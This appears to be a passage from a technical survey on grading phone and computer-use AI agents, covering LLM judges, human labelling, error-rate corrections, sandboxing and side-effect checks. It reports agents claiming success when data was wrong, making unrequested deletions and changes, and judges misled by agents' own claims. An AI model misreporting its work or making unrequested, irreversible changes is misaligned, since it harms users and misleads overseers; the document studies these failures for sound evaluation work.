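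A benchmark has to tell the judge what to do when essential information about a run is missing. In the last stage of MemGUI-Bench, Liu and colleagues use a strict rule. If the information is in neither the descriptions nor the screenshots, the judge must fail the run rather than guess. A lenient rule would let the judge infer success from a logical sequence of actions.

The lenient rule gives a false pass if the phone ignored the tap on Save or the app rejected the form without a visible message. The strict rule gives a false fail if the app saved the event as usual. Which rule makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the missing result was actually right:

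| 100 runs that end without showing the result | False passes under the lenient rule | False fails under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| The event was saved in 90 | 10 | 90 |
| The event was saved in 20 | 80 | 20 |

The lenient rule therefore suits reliable agents and the strict rule suits unreliable ones, but the benchmark is supposed to measure how reliable an agent is. The strict rule also favours agents that open the event after saving it. That is a good habit, but an agent shouldn't fail for skipping it if the request doesn't ask for it.

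It is better to make sure the result is visible. Several VenusBench-Mobile requests include an instruction to stay on the final screen, for example by leaving a finished drawing open. This works for a drawing, but a task with results in three apps can't end on all of them.

Another option is to look for the missing evidence on the phone itself. In *ProRe* (2025), a general-purpose model decides what needs checking, sends other agents to check it, and reaches a verdict from their reports. For Anna's call, one of those agents could open 20 October in the calendar and read the event. The phone must still be in the state the first agent left it in. The checking agents can also make mistakes, including changing what they were sent to look at.

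### Where judges go wrong

A judge can make mistakes when something happens between screenshots. *AndroidDaily* describes an agent that chose the right cinema from a list, but while it was working out where to tap, the app inserted an AI-written answer above the list and pushed the cinemas down, so the tap landed on a different item. A judge that compares the tap with the screenshot the agent was using would conclude that the agent had tapped the right cinema. It has to look at the next screen to see that the wrong page opened. A judge may also doubt a run that succeeded if a short confirmation message, such as "Event saved", appears and disappears between two screenshots.

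AndroidDaily tried different models as the judge and traced the vast majority of false passes to the judge missing a small visual detail that showed an error, such as a wrong item or an unmet condition. The "250 g" in the coffee example is that kind of detail.

The prompt may affect how accurately a model reads a screen. In another AndroidDaily example, an agent was supposed to choose pizza from a menu that had none, and tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When the researchers showed the same model the same picture and only asked about its contents, it correctly found no pizza. The longer prompt, with its list of possible actions and the history of the run, seems to have made the model less accurate. The model was acting as an agent, not a judge, but the example suggests that a narrow question about one screen ("Which size is selected?") is safer than a broad question about a whole run.

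In long runs, a judge can also lose details it saw correctly. A judge that keeps notes has to choose what to record before it sees how the run ends. It might note the price of a jacket at step 5 but not the seller, and then miss at step 30 that the agent ordered from a different shop. Letting the judge go back to earlier screenshots, as in MemGUI-Bench, solves this only if the judge detects that its notes are missing something.

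Finally, the agent's own claims can mislead the judge. A trajectory can include the agent's messages and its reasons for each action, such as "I tapped Save, so the event is now in the calendar", and the judge may treat such a claim as fact. Chai and colleagues recommend having several models vote to reduce mistakes, but voting helps less if they all read the same misleading sentence. It is safer to show the judge only the actions and screens. When the task is to answer a question, the judge has to read the agent's reply and should compare it with a reference answer or with the screen the answer came from.

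## Measuring automated graders against human judgement

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if people know how often it makes them and in which direction. To measure this, researchers have people label finished runs as done or not done, then compare the judge's verdicts with those labels, and they can test checkers the same way.

### Labelling the runs

For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone runs as successes or failures. Two to four students judged each run separately, using a video, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. Pairs who judged the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The students then discussed the disputed runs and settled on one label for each. Across all 931 runs, the final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

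A judge that agreed with individual labellers 88.4% of the time would be doing about as well as another person.

Labellers need written rules, and *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) includes the ones its labellers used. A run succeeds only if the final screen clearly shows that the agent reached the goal and met every explicit requirement. It fails if the agent missed a part, entered wrong information or left the final state ambiguous. In unclear cases, labellers explain their decision and flag the run for a reviewer. One example task is to start a Tencent Meeting session and then send Yuan the WeChat message "I have joined the meeting". The run fails if the meeting never started or the message went to someone else.

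The rule for labelling ambiguous states affects how accurate judges appear. If no screenshot shows the saved call with Anna, human annotators may label the run "failed" even though the event exists in the database. A judge that correctly passes the run then appears to have made a mistake.

### Six measures from one table

The researchers behind *AndroidDaily* reviewed 879 runs by hand, in three rounds, and compared the labels with their judge's verdicts:

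| | People: done | People: not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the run | 188 | 86 | 274 |
| Judge failed the run | 25 | 580 | 605 |
| Total | 213 | 666 | 879 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the labels | (188 + 580) / 879 | 87.4% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that were really done | 188 / 274 | 68.6% |
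| Recall | Share of good runs that the judge passed | 188 / 213 | 88.3% |
| False-pass rate | Share of bad runs that the judge passed | 86 / 666 | 12.9% |

Accuracy looks good here partly because most runs failed. A program that failed every run without looking would score 75.8%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge passed 31.2% of the runs and people passed 24.2%. If both had passed runs at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 59.7% of them.

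kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.874 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that fails every run gets 0.

Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 77.2% here.

Precision depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. With the same recall and false-pass rate, 98% of the judge's passes would be correct for an agent that completes 90% of its tasks, but only 26% for one that completes 5%. Precision measured on one set of runs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another set with a different success rate.

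### How grader errors distort scores

An agent's measured success rate includes the good runs that the grader passed and the bad runs that it wrongly passed:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Suppose a grader passes 95% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. An agent with a true success rate of 20% gets an observed rate of 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 35%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% gets 87.5%. The weaker agent's rate is 15 points too high and the stronger agent's is 2.5 points too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 52.5.

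The formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (recall − false-pass rate)

For the agent at 35%, this gives (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), which is 20% again.

The correction becomes unreliable when recall and the false-pass rate are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. If they are equal, the grader passes good and bad runs equally often, and its scores contain no information about the agent.

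The formula also fails when the judge's error rates differ between agents. The weakest agent in *AndroidDaily*, MAI-UI-8B, scored 9.7%. Correcting that score with the judge's overall error rates gives a true rate of about −4%, which is impossible. The judge probably passed fewer of this agent's bad runs than its overall rate of 12.9%, perhaps because runs that go wrong early are easy to recognise as failures.

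If a judge's error rates differ between agents, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A completes 50% of its tasks and agent B completes 45%, and the judge passes 95% of successful runs from both. If it also passes 10% of A's failed runs but 30% of B's, because B's failures look more convincing, A scores 52.5% and B scores 59.3%.

### Results from phone benchmarks

One of the earlier tests of a phone judge comes from Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-BENCH*, a benchmark of 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps. The table compares it with tests of three judges from the previous section:

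| Test | Runs | Labels | Agreement | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one app per task | Two agents per language, up to 600 runs | Human evaluators | F1 of 92.6% (English) and 88.4% (Chinese) | Not broken down |
| Chen and colleagues, several apps per task | Four agents per language, up to 160 runs | Human evaluators | F1 of 83.3% (English) and 85.7% (Chinese) | Both kinds at similar rates |
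| Chai and colleagues, A3 | 50 tasks | People checked the verdicts | 80% to 86% correct, depending on the model | Not broken down |
| Liu and colleagues, MemGUI-Bench | 256 | Three experts per run, then consensus | F1 of 81.2% | 11 false passes, 13 false fails |
| *AndroidDaily* | 879 | Three rounds of review | 87.4% accuracy, F1 of 77.2% | 86 false passes, 25 false fails |

SPA-Bench's F1 scores for tasks that span several apps are based on very few successes. The judge passed only six of the 80 English runs, and its F1 of 83.3% is consistent with five correct passes, one false pass and one false fail. The Chinese score is consistent with three correct passes and one false pass. One more false pass would have lowered the English F1 to 77%.

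Liu and colleagues later tried the SPA-Bench judge on 78 new runs. It still did well on tasks within one app, with an F1 of up to 92.5%. On the 24 runs across several apps, its F1 was between 40% and 61.5%, depending on the model. Most of the errors were successful runs marked as failures. Even the better versions recognised only four of the eight successes, while Liu and colleagues' own judge recognised at least seven. The gap is large, although eight successes are too few for a precise comparison and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method.

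MemGUI-Bench uses a cheaper version of its judge for its main results, in which a smaller model describes each step. This version made 24 mistakes in the 256 runs, while the version with the stronger model throughout made nine and cost about three times as much. The cheaper version's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out. It passed 63 runs and the experts passed 65, so the average score was almost right. The errors wouldn't cancel out for a better agent. With the same error rates, an agent that completed 80% of its tasks would score about 65%.

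The A3 test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now outdated, and it was too small to rank them. GPT-4o was right on 43 of the 50 tasks, Claude on 41 and Gemini on 40. With so few tasks, GPT-4o's real accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

SPA-Bench also used GPT-4o as its judge, and both that model and the agents it graded are now dated. Several of the agents completed almost nothing, so their failures may have been easy to spot. *AndroidDaily* tested GPT-4o in its own judge, where it passed 279 (42%) of the 666 runs that human graders had marked as failures. It would have reported a success rate of 53%, compared with the human graders' 24%. Gemini 3 Pro, the model *AndroidDaily* chose, passed 86 (13%) of the failed runs. Recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed, varied much less, from 82% to 92% across the five models tested, so the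 choice of model mattered mainly for catching failures.

Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the agents in that study. The published counts combine all the agents' runs, so readers can't tell from them whether it graded its own runs more leniently.

Later tests also found good agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, the judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested its judge on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge's kappa with each of four annotators was at least 0.64. The judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias. But most of those runs had only one human label, which makes it hard to tell whether the judge or the annotator was wrong when they disagreed.

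### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed recent study of a judge. It concerns computer use in general, and its test runs come from websites rather than phones, but the problems are similar because the judge has to work from screenshots and a list of actions.

The Universal Verifier, an automated judge, scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is the share of available points the agent earns on a list of criteria. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because of a login wall, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

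A model writes the criteria from the request alone, before it sees the run. In an earlier version, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored them, and the model tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Each criterion also has to be independent of the others, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

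The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria once from the agent's actions and text, and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an unsupported claim. In another pass, it looks for actions the user didn't request. One typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The false-fail rate is the share of good runs that a judge marked as failed.

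| Judge and model | In-house: false passes | In-house: false fails | In-house: kappa | Outside: false passes | Outside: false fails | Outside: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
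| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The verifier almost never passed an unsuccessful run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. At the in-house error rates, an agent that completed 90% of its tasks would score about 61%.

The paper attributes the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than a stronger model, but the in-house results are more mixed. They show that the newer model did more to prevent false passes, while the design did more to improve overall agreement. With GPT-4o, WebVoyager had a false-pass rate of 45% and a kappa of 0.31. Switching WebVoyager to the newer model cut the false-pass rate to 10% and raised kappa to 0.43. The Universal Verifier with GPT-4o had a false-pass rate of 36% and a kappa of 0.53.

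The outside annotators labelled each run twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading its reasoning. They changed 34 outcome labels, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The verifier's kappa with their labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

The outside results in the table use the second set of labels, which favours the Universal Verifier because the annotators had read its reasoning but not the older judges'. The choice of labels also affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the second set, the claim holds, with a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and people and 0.53 between two people. On the first set, the rate of agreement was about 79% in both cases, but the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people.

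Some of the changed labels were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, and an annotator passed the run, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, about a parcel pick-up point, the agent listed services that did not appear on any screen, and the annotator had accepted them because they sounded plausible. But a persuasive explanation can also lead an annotator to change a correct label. Finding out how many of the changes were right would require a review by someone who had seen neither the verifier's reasoning nor the first labels.

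Rosset and colleagues also regraded old benchmark runs, which shows how much the choice of judge can affect a comparison. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave Fara-7B 74.6% and an agent using GPT-5 90.6%, a gap of 16 points. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%, a gap of 33 points. The Universal Verifier's scores are probably too low, because it fails many good runs, but a high false-pass rate in the original judge would explain the smaller gap.

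### Why human labels are not the truth

People who label runs usually see the same screenshots as the judge, so they can't tell whether a tap on Save worked if no later screen shows the result. If the judge and the labeller both count the tap as successful, they will agree but may both be wrong.

People also overlook small details. *AndroidDaily* gave 100 visually ambiguous runs to five non-experts. Without the written guideline for each task, they agreed with the experts' labels on 49% to 60% of the runs. With it, agreement rose to between 56% and 67%, mostly because they accepted fewer runs that only looked successful. The automated judge agreed with the experts on 73% of the runs.

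Without the guideline, the five labellers also agreed with each other on 68% to 82% of the runs, more often than any of them agreed with the experts. They seem to have missed many of the same details, so high agreement between labellers doesn't prove that their labels are right.

Other disagreements come from how people read the request, even when they agree on what happened. Suppose a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books the same table through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would accept this because they mainly want the table. Under the rules of Guo and colleagues, the run would fail because the agent missed an explicit requirement.

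Expert labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 web runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a picture of a phone screen.

People find some judgements harder than others. In the Universal Verifier study, two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.57 on the outcome and 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of whether agents base their answers on what they have seen, found that people and automated judges rarely disagreed about task success, but disagreed more often about whether the agent had seen the necessary evidence and whether its claims matched it. High agreement on success therefore doesn't imply high agreement on these finer judgements.

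When an app's database is readable, testers can compare an automated judge's verdict and the human label with what the app stored, such as a calendar entry. This can show how often judges and people wrongly assume that something was saved, but it won't settle how to read an unclear request.

### Choosing a grader and a sample size

A checker is the best choice when the phone stores the result and the request has an exact answer. A judge makes sense when the data is out of reach or success depends on meaning or appearance, and when there are too many runs for people to review. People should label the runs used to test the judge and decide disputed cases. They should also review the runs themselves when a study is small or a few verdicts would change its conclusion.

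The number of labels depends on the claim. For a false-pass rate, only the bad runs count:

| Claim about the false-pass rate | Bad runs needed |
|---|---|
| It is about 10%, give or take 5 points | About 140 |
| It is about 10%, give or take 3 points | About 380 |
| It is below 5%, after finding no false passes | About 60 |
| It is below 1%, after finding no false passes | About 300 |

These figures assume a random sample and the usual 95% confidence level. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks, finding 140 bad runs requires labelling about 700 runs. In one in-house test, the Universal Verifier passed none of the bad runs, but the reported percentages imply there were only about 59, so the real rate at which it passes bad runs could still have been as high as 5%. The researchers had also used that set to develop the verifier, so it may do worse on new runs.

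To correct one agent's score, it can be easier to have people label random samples of the runs the judge passed and the runs it failed. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the agent's runs. People check 100 passes and find that 85 completed the task, then check 100 fails and find that 5 did. The corrected success rate is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 53%. This method avoids dividing by a small number and doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, but it needs new labels for each one.

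## Messages, purchases and deletions: testing and grading side effects

A grader can confirm that an agent sent the requested message but miss that the agent sent it twice or deleted a contact along the way. Phone tests must therefore catch changes nobody requested, even when the agent also did what the user wanted. They must also handle requested actions that reach other people or cannot be undone, such as texting a friend, paying for a ticket or closing an account. The test has to keep these actions from affecting real people or spending real money, while still checking that the agent carried them out.

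### Keeping test actions away from real people

Text messages are the easiest actions to contain. AndroidWorld runs on an emulator with an emulated modem instead of a connection to a phone network. The agent writes and sends a text as usual, and the phone records it, but nobody receives it. The test leaves out anything that depends on a real network or another person, such as a text that fails to arrive or a reply saying "wrong number".

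Chat and social apps need a server, so *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs its own on the test computer. Some of its 201 tasks use Mattermost, a workplace chat app, and others use Mastodon, an open-source alternative to X. Both are real products. The researchers fill the servers with prepared accounts and posts, and restore a saved copy of the data before each task. The agent can post anything without reaching anyone, but nobody answers a post, reports it or blocks the account.

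MobileWorld's mail and shopping apps are less realistic. The mail app imitates Gmail but has no mail server. When the agent sends an email, the app writes the recipient, subject, text and attachments to a file for the grader. The shop has a simple substitute for a server, and it reports the basket and delivery details when the agent taps the checkout button. The agent never has to deal with a bounced email or a declined card.

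MobileWorld is only partly isolated from outside services. Its private servers keep the agent's chats and orders from reaching those services, but they don't confine what it does in the browser. In one example task, the agent searches Google for today's temperature in Beijing, and other tasks use outside tools such as GitHub's. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of agent benchmarks, therefore goes too far in crediting MobileWorld with complete isolation.

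Researchers can't run their own copy of WeChat or the payment app Alipay, so some build replicas. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone in a web browser. The phone has 28 apps, including replicas of WeChat, Alipay and eBay. An agent can transfer money or close an account in the simulation, and a reset undoes the change. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) describes a larger set of 63 apps, which store orders, budgets and itineraries that a program can check. The simulated apps in *APPSim-Bench* (2026) also use invented data and have no link to real accounts or payment systems.

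Replicas let researchers test actions that would be reckless on a real account. On seven payment tasks, such as transferring money or adding a bank card, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 64.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues read the runs and found no explicit refusals. They present the success rate as a measure of ability, not of whether the agent should have acted without asking.

However, a replica covers only part of the original app. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) built 34 replicas from screenshots and recordings of real use, then compared four of them with the original apps. When each kind of page was weighted by how often people visited it, the replicas displayed 97.7% of the pages, let the agent navigate to 92.4%, and reproduced the functions of 73.0%. For one app, the last figure was only 51.0%. The replicas leave out some of the deeper functions that rely on a company's servers,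 and purchases depend on such functions.

Wu and colleagues checked their simulator by running the same tasks on a real phone. An agent they had trained passed 72.9% of 59 tasks on the phone and 76.7% in the simulator. But they had first dropped eight tasks, including three that would have changed an account permanently, so the comparison doesn't cover the irreversible actions for which replicas are most useful. The simulator also has no fraud checks or sudden delays unless someone builds them in, and either could interrupt a real payment.

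The remaining option is to use the real app and stop before the last step. *AndroidDaily* takes this approach, using the researchers' own accounts. Its written guidelines can forbid a final payment or a message to an unrelated person, and a human operator watches each run and can abort it. The agent faces live prices and the app's real behaviour, but because the test stops before the final step, an agent that would have paid with the wrong card gets the same result as one that would have paid correctly.

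Stopping early also protects less well than using a replica. The guideline is a rule for the judge, which reviews the run afterwards, so only the operator can prevent a payment. If the operator steps in just as the agent is about to break the rule, the run should count as a failure, because repeating it as though the phone had crashed would hide the agent's mistake.

### What a record of a sent message proves

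Suppose the request is to text "Running late" to 555-0100. AndroidWorld empties the phone's message store before the run, then looks for a record with the right number and text. If it finds one, the record must have appeared during the run, and its recipient and wording are right. The check that Rawles and colleagues print doesn't require it to be the only message:

| What happened | Is there a matching record? | Did the agent do the task properly? |
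|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the text once | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sent the text twice | Yes | No |
| The agent also sent it to another number | Yes | No |
| The agent left it as a draft | Possibly | No |
| The phone sent it, but the network lost it | Yes | Yes, but nobody received it |

Two more checks would fix most of this. Because the message store was empty at the start, the checker can require exactly one outgoing message at the end. It can also require that Android has marked the message as sent, rather than as a draft, waiting or failed. The checker should treat different formats of the same phone number as equal, or it will fail an agent whose phone added the country code.

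Neither addition proves that the message was delivered, because "sent" on an emulator means only that the emulated modem accepted it. This matters little if the test is about operating the messaging app, but it would matter for a task such as "make sure Anna knows I'm late", where a careful agent might wait for a reply.

A server-side check provides more information. When the agent posts in Mattermost, Kong and colleagues look for the message in the server's database. A match proves that the message left the phone and that the server accepted it, but not that a colleague read it. The database also shows which account posted the message and in which channel, along with anything else the agent posted.

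The additional data helps only if the checker uses it. In one Mastodon task, the agent must reply to a post about moussaka. As described, the checker fetches the reply and compares its text with the expected text, so it might miss a second reply or a stray post elsewhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark with tasks in the chat app Delta Chat, also checks for the exact outgoing message. An exact match strictly tests the wording of one message, but the checker must also examine the other messages to detect unwanted ones.

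Kong and colleagues say that 95 of their tasks (47.3%) rely on databases of apps they host themselves. But they list only 41 tasks for Mastodon and 18 for Mattermost, so at most 59 tasks can use those apps' databases. At least 36 must therefore rely on something else, perhaps a database on the phone. Probably less than a third of all tasks have server-side evidence.

### Catching changes nobody requested

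*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that buys the right flight but also submits the user's card details to a third party. If the benchmark checks only for the requested change, the run passes because the booking exists.

Their solution is to compare everything. OpenApps consists of six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and the whole state of all six fits in a small text file. For each task, the researchers define the state that should result:

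score = 1 if the whole state equals the target state, otherwise 0

A missing event, an extra message or a changed to-do item all give a score of 0. This rule is strict and easy to apply, but the score doesn't show what went wrong. An agent that did nothing gets the same 0 as one that completed the task but also wiped the calendar. A single target state also suits only tasks with one correct result. If the agent adds a harmless full stop to an event's description, the states no longer match and the agent scores 0.

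Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, keep those cases apart. They tested agents on Windows desktop programs, not phones, with 28 tasks such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. They save a snapshot of the relevant files, database rows and windows before and after each run. Each task lists the changes it allows and forbids. The grader then combines the agent's own report with the state of the data:

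| | Data as it should be | Data wrong or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent stops, fails or runs out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

Six agents attempted each task once, following instructions written by experts:

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
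| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 did no damage because it did almost nothing, completing one task out of 28. A benchmark should therefore report the success rate alongside the damage rate.

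Reintjes and colleagues call the sum of the two invalid columns the "unsafe side-effect rate", which ranges from 0% to 35.7%. The name is misleading because the total includes errors other than unrequested changes. In one invalid success, the agent added the right patient but entered the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. This is a serious error, but the agent was making a requested change. A run also counts as an invalid success if the agent changes nothing and returns the wrong patient number. For some agents, the share of runs with unrequested changes must therefore be lower than the total, but the table doesn't show by how much.

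MobileGym comes closer to measuring unrequested changes alone, using simulated phones. It compares the phone's whole state before and after each run and reports anything outside the task's permitted changes as an unexpected side effect. The nine agents tested each had at least one side effect in between 4.7% and 14.5% of their runs. Agents that solved more tasks did not always have fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 45.7% of the tasks and had the highest side-effect rate, 14.5%, while Step-GUI-4B solved 12.9% and had a rate of 7.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 58.8%, and had a rate of 5.5%. The rate gives a changed setting the same weight as a message to the wrong person, so two agents with equal rates may differ greatly in the harm they do.

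When a judge can't read the stored data, it has to find the damage on the screens. AndroidDaily's judge, which checks runs against written guidelines, can fail an otherwise successful run for breaking a prohibition. The final review against those guidelines cut false passes from 106 to 86 in 879 runs. That review also covers what the agent had to do and how good its reply was, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the prohibitions. Prohibitions work only for damage that someone foresaw. A guideline for a coffee purchase may forbid placing an order, but its writer is unlikely to think of forbidding the agent to unfollow a friend.

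Rosset and colleagues argue that no list of criteria can cover every way a task might go wrong, so their Universal Verifier makes a separate pass through the finished run to look for unrequested actions that matter, such as an extra item in the basket. These actions almost always make the outcome a failure, but they only partly reduce the score for how well the agent worked, depending on how serious they are. The reported accuracy is for the verifier as a whole, including this pass, so it doesn't show how many unrequested actions the pass catches.

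### One deletion under six methods

Suppose a recipe app holds lentil soup, tomato soup, onion soup, apple pie and pancakes. The user asks the agent to delete the lentil soup. The agent selects all three soups, deletes them and reports success. Each method would treat the run differently:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Check only that the lentil soup is gone | Pass |
| Ullrich and colleagues, OpenApps | Fail, because the recipes don't match the target |
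| Wu and colleagues, MobileGym | Goal reached, with the two other deletions reported as unexpected |
| Reintjes and colleagues, LegacyWorld | Invalid success |
| *AndroidDaily* | Fail, if the guideline protects other recipes and the judge notices the deletions |
| Rosset and colleagues, Universal Verifier | Failed outcome and a lower process score, if the separate pass notices the deletions |

The three methods that compare stored data catch the deletions however the agent made them. The two judges depend on the screenshots, where the only sign may be the words "3 selected" at the top of one screen, the kind of detail that judges miss. If the agent deletes the soups by command, no screenshot may show it.

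Comparing the data before and after a task misses anything the agent reverses. If the agent texts the wrong person and then deletes the message, the message store looks unchanged. A log that the agent can't edit solves this. MobileWorld's mail app, for example, records each email as the agent sends it, so the record can remain even if the agent later deletes the email from the sent folder.

### Which changes to permit

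Some data on a phone also changes by itself. Opening a recipe may update the time it was last viewed, searching adds to the search history, and a calendar may record when it last synchronised. If the grader requires everything else to stay the same, it will fail nearly every correct run.

Some benchmarks avoid many false alarms by checking only part of the data. MobileGym compares only the data an agent can change, which it keeps separate from public content such as posts and products. LegacyWorld monitors selected files and records instead of the whole computer, so an agent can damage something outside the selection and still get a valid result.

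Other benchmarks need an explicit list. For the lentil soup, it might look like this:

| Data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Lentil soup | Must be gone |
| All other recipes | Must keep the same name, ingredients and directions |
| Time each recipe was last viewed | May change |
| Search history in the recipe app | May gain entries |
| Messages, contacts, calendar and payments | Must not change |
| System logs, temporary files and battery level | Ignore |

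The rules should name the particular fields that may change. If they allowed any change to the recipe table because it stores viewing times, they would also allow an agent to delete the other soup recipes.

The list of permitted changes must also include the consequences of the request. Buying a train ticket, for example, adds an order, lowers the account balance and may create a notification. The rule should require the balance to fall by exactly the ticket's price, because permitting any change to the balance would hide a second purchase.

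To find harmless changes, a tester can leave the phone alone for as long as a typical run takes and compare its data before and after. The tester can then have several people do the task properly, by different routes, and look at what else changed. Someone should review each difference before adding it to the list of harmless changes, since people also make mistakes.

In MobileGym, AI coding agents list the changes each task permits, based on a person's description of the expected outcome. Automated tests then cover success, failure, partial completion and unintended side effects, and a person carries out every task from start to finish. The procedure is sound, but a single walk-through can't reveal every harmless change that another valid route would cause. Some reported side effects may be harmless changes that nobody thought to permit.

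### Failed runs that leave damage

A success rate treats all failures alike. If the agent had deleted the tomato and onion soup recipes and then given up, it would have scored 0, the same as an agent that never opened the app. The user would have to restore two recipes in the first case, but could simply run the task again in the second.

Kong and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in which an agent had to rename every file in the Downloads folder, numbering the files by date. After renaming several, it failed to keep track of which ones it had done and renamed them again, which left files with the wrong names. The original names were gone too, so the user couldn't easily start over.

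LegacyWorld gives some idea of how common this is. Each agent also attempted the 28 tasks with instructions that a model had written from screen recordings. Across both sets of instructions, the agents stopped, failed or ran out of time in 167 runs, and 8 of those (5%) left the data wrong or damaged. Many of the unsuccessful runs that did no damage came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, which completed very little. The other four agents left the data wrong or damaged in 6 of their 62 unsuccessful runs (about 10%). These numbers are small and come from desktop programs, so they are only a rough guide to phones.

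In the runs with expert instructions, the agents reported success 97 times, and 19 of those runs (20%) were invalid. An invalid success can be worse than a failure, because the user has no reason to check the data.

Training rewards can also leave damage in failed runs unpenalized. Wu and colleagues trained an agent in MobileGym with a reward based on the share of the task's goals it achieved. Under their formula, a run that completes the task but makes an unexpected change loses 20% of its reward. The penalty applies only to completed tasks, so an agent that completes half the task and deletes something loses nothing for the deletion.

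## Running the test: resets, real phones, repeated trials and reported scores

Even an accurate checker gives misleading scores if the phone's state changes between runs. A different app version or data left over from an earlier task may change the result, and that change will look like a difference in the agent's skill.

### What to hold fixed

In AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues keep nearly everything about the phone constant. Every task runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, which determines the versions of built-in apps such as Contacts. They also fix the clock and the versions of the open-source apps.

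| What to hold fixed | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| App and Android versions | A button moves, or a checker looks for data in the wrong place |
| Clock | "Tomorrow" means a different date, so the expected answer is wrong |
| Starting data | An event from an earlier run satisfies the checker |
| Seed | One agent has to copy a short note and another a long one |
| Network | A web page changes or doesn't load |

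The network is the hardest to control. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* could use only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks. It excluded 40 tasks that need outside services for which it had no credentials, and another 57 because their chat servers were unstable on the test machines. It also excluded eight shopping tasks that failed in every run of every model, apparently because the shop never sent the order to the grader. If all 105 had been counted as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 48%. Some of the remaining 96 tasks still need the live internet.

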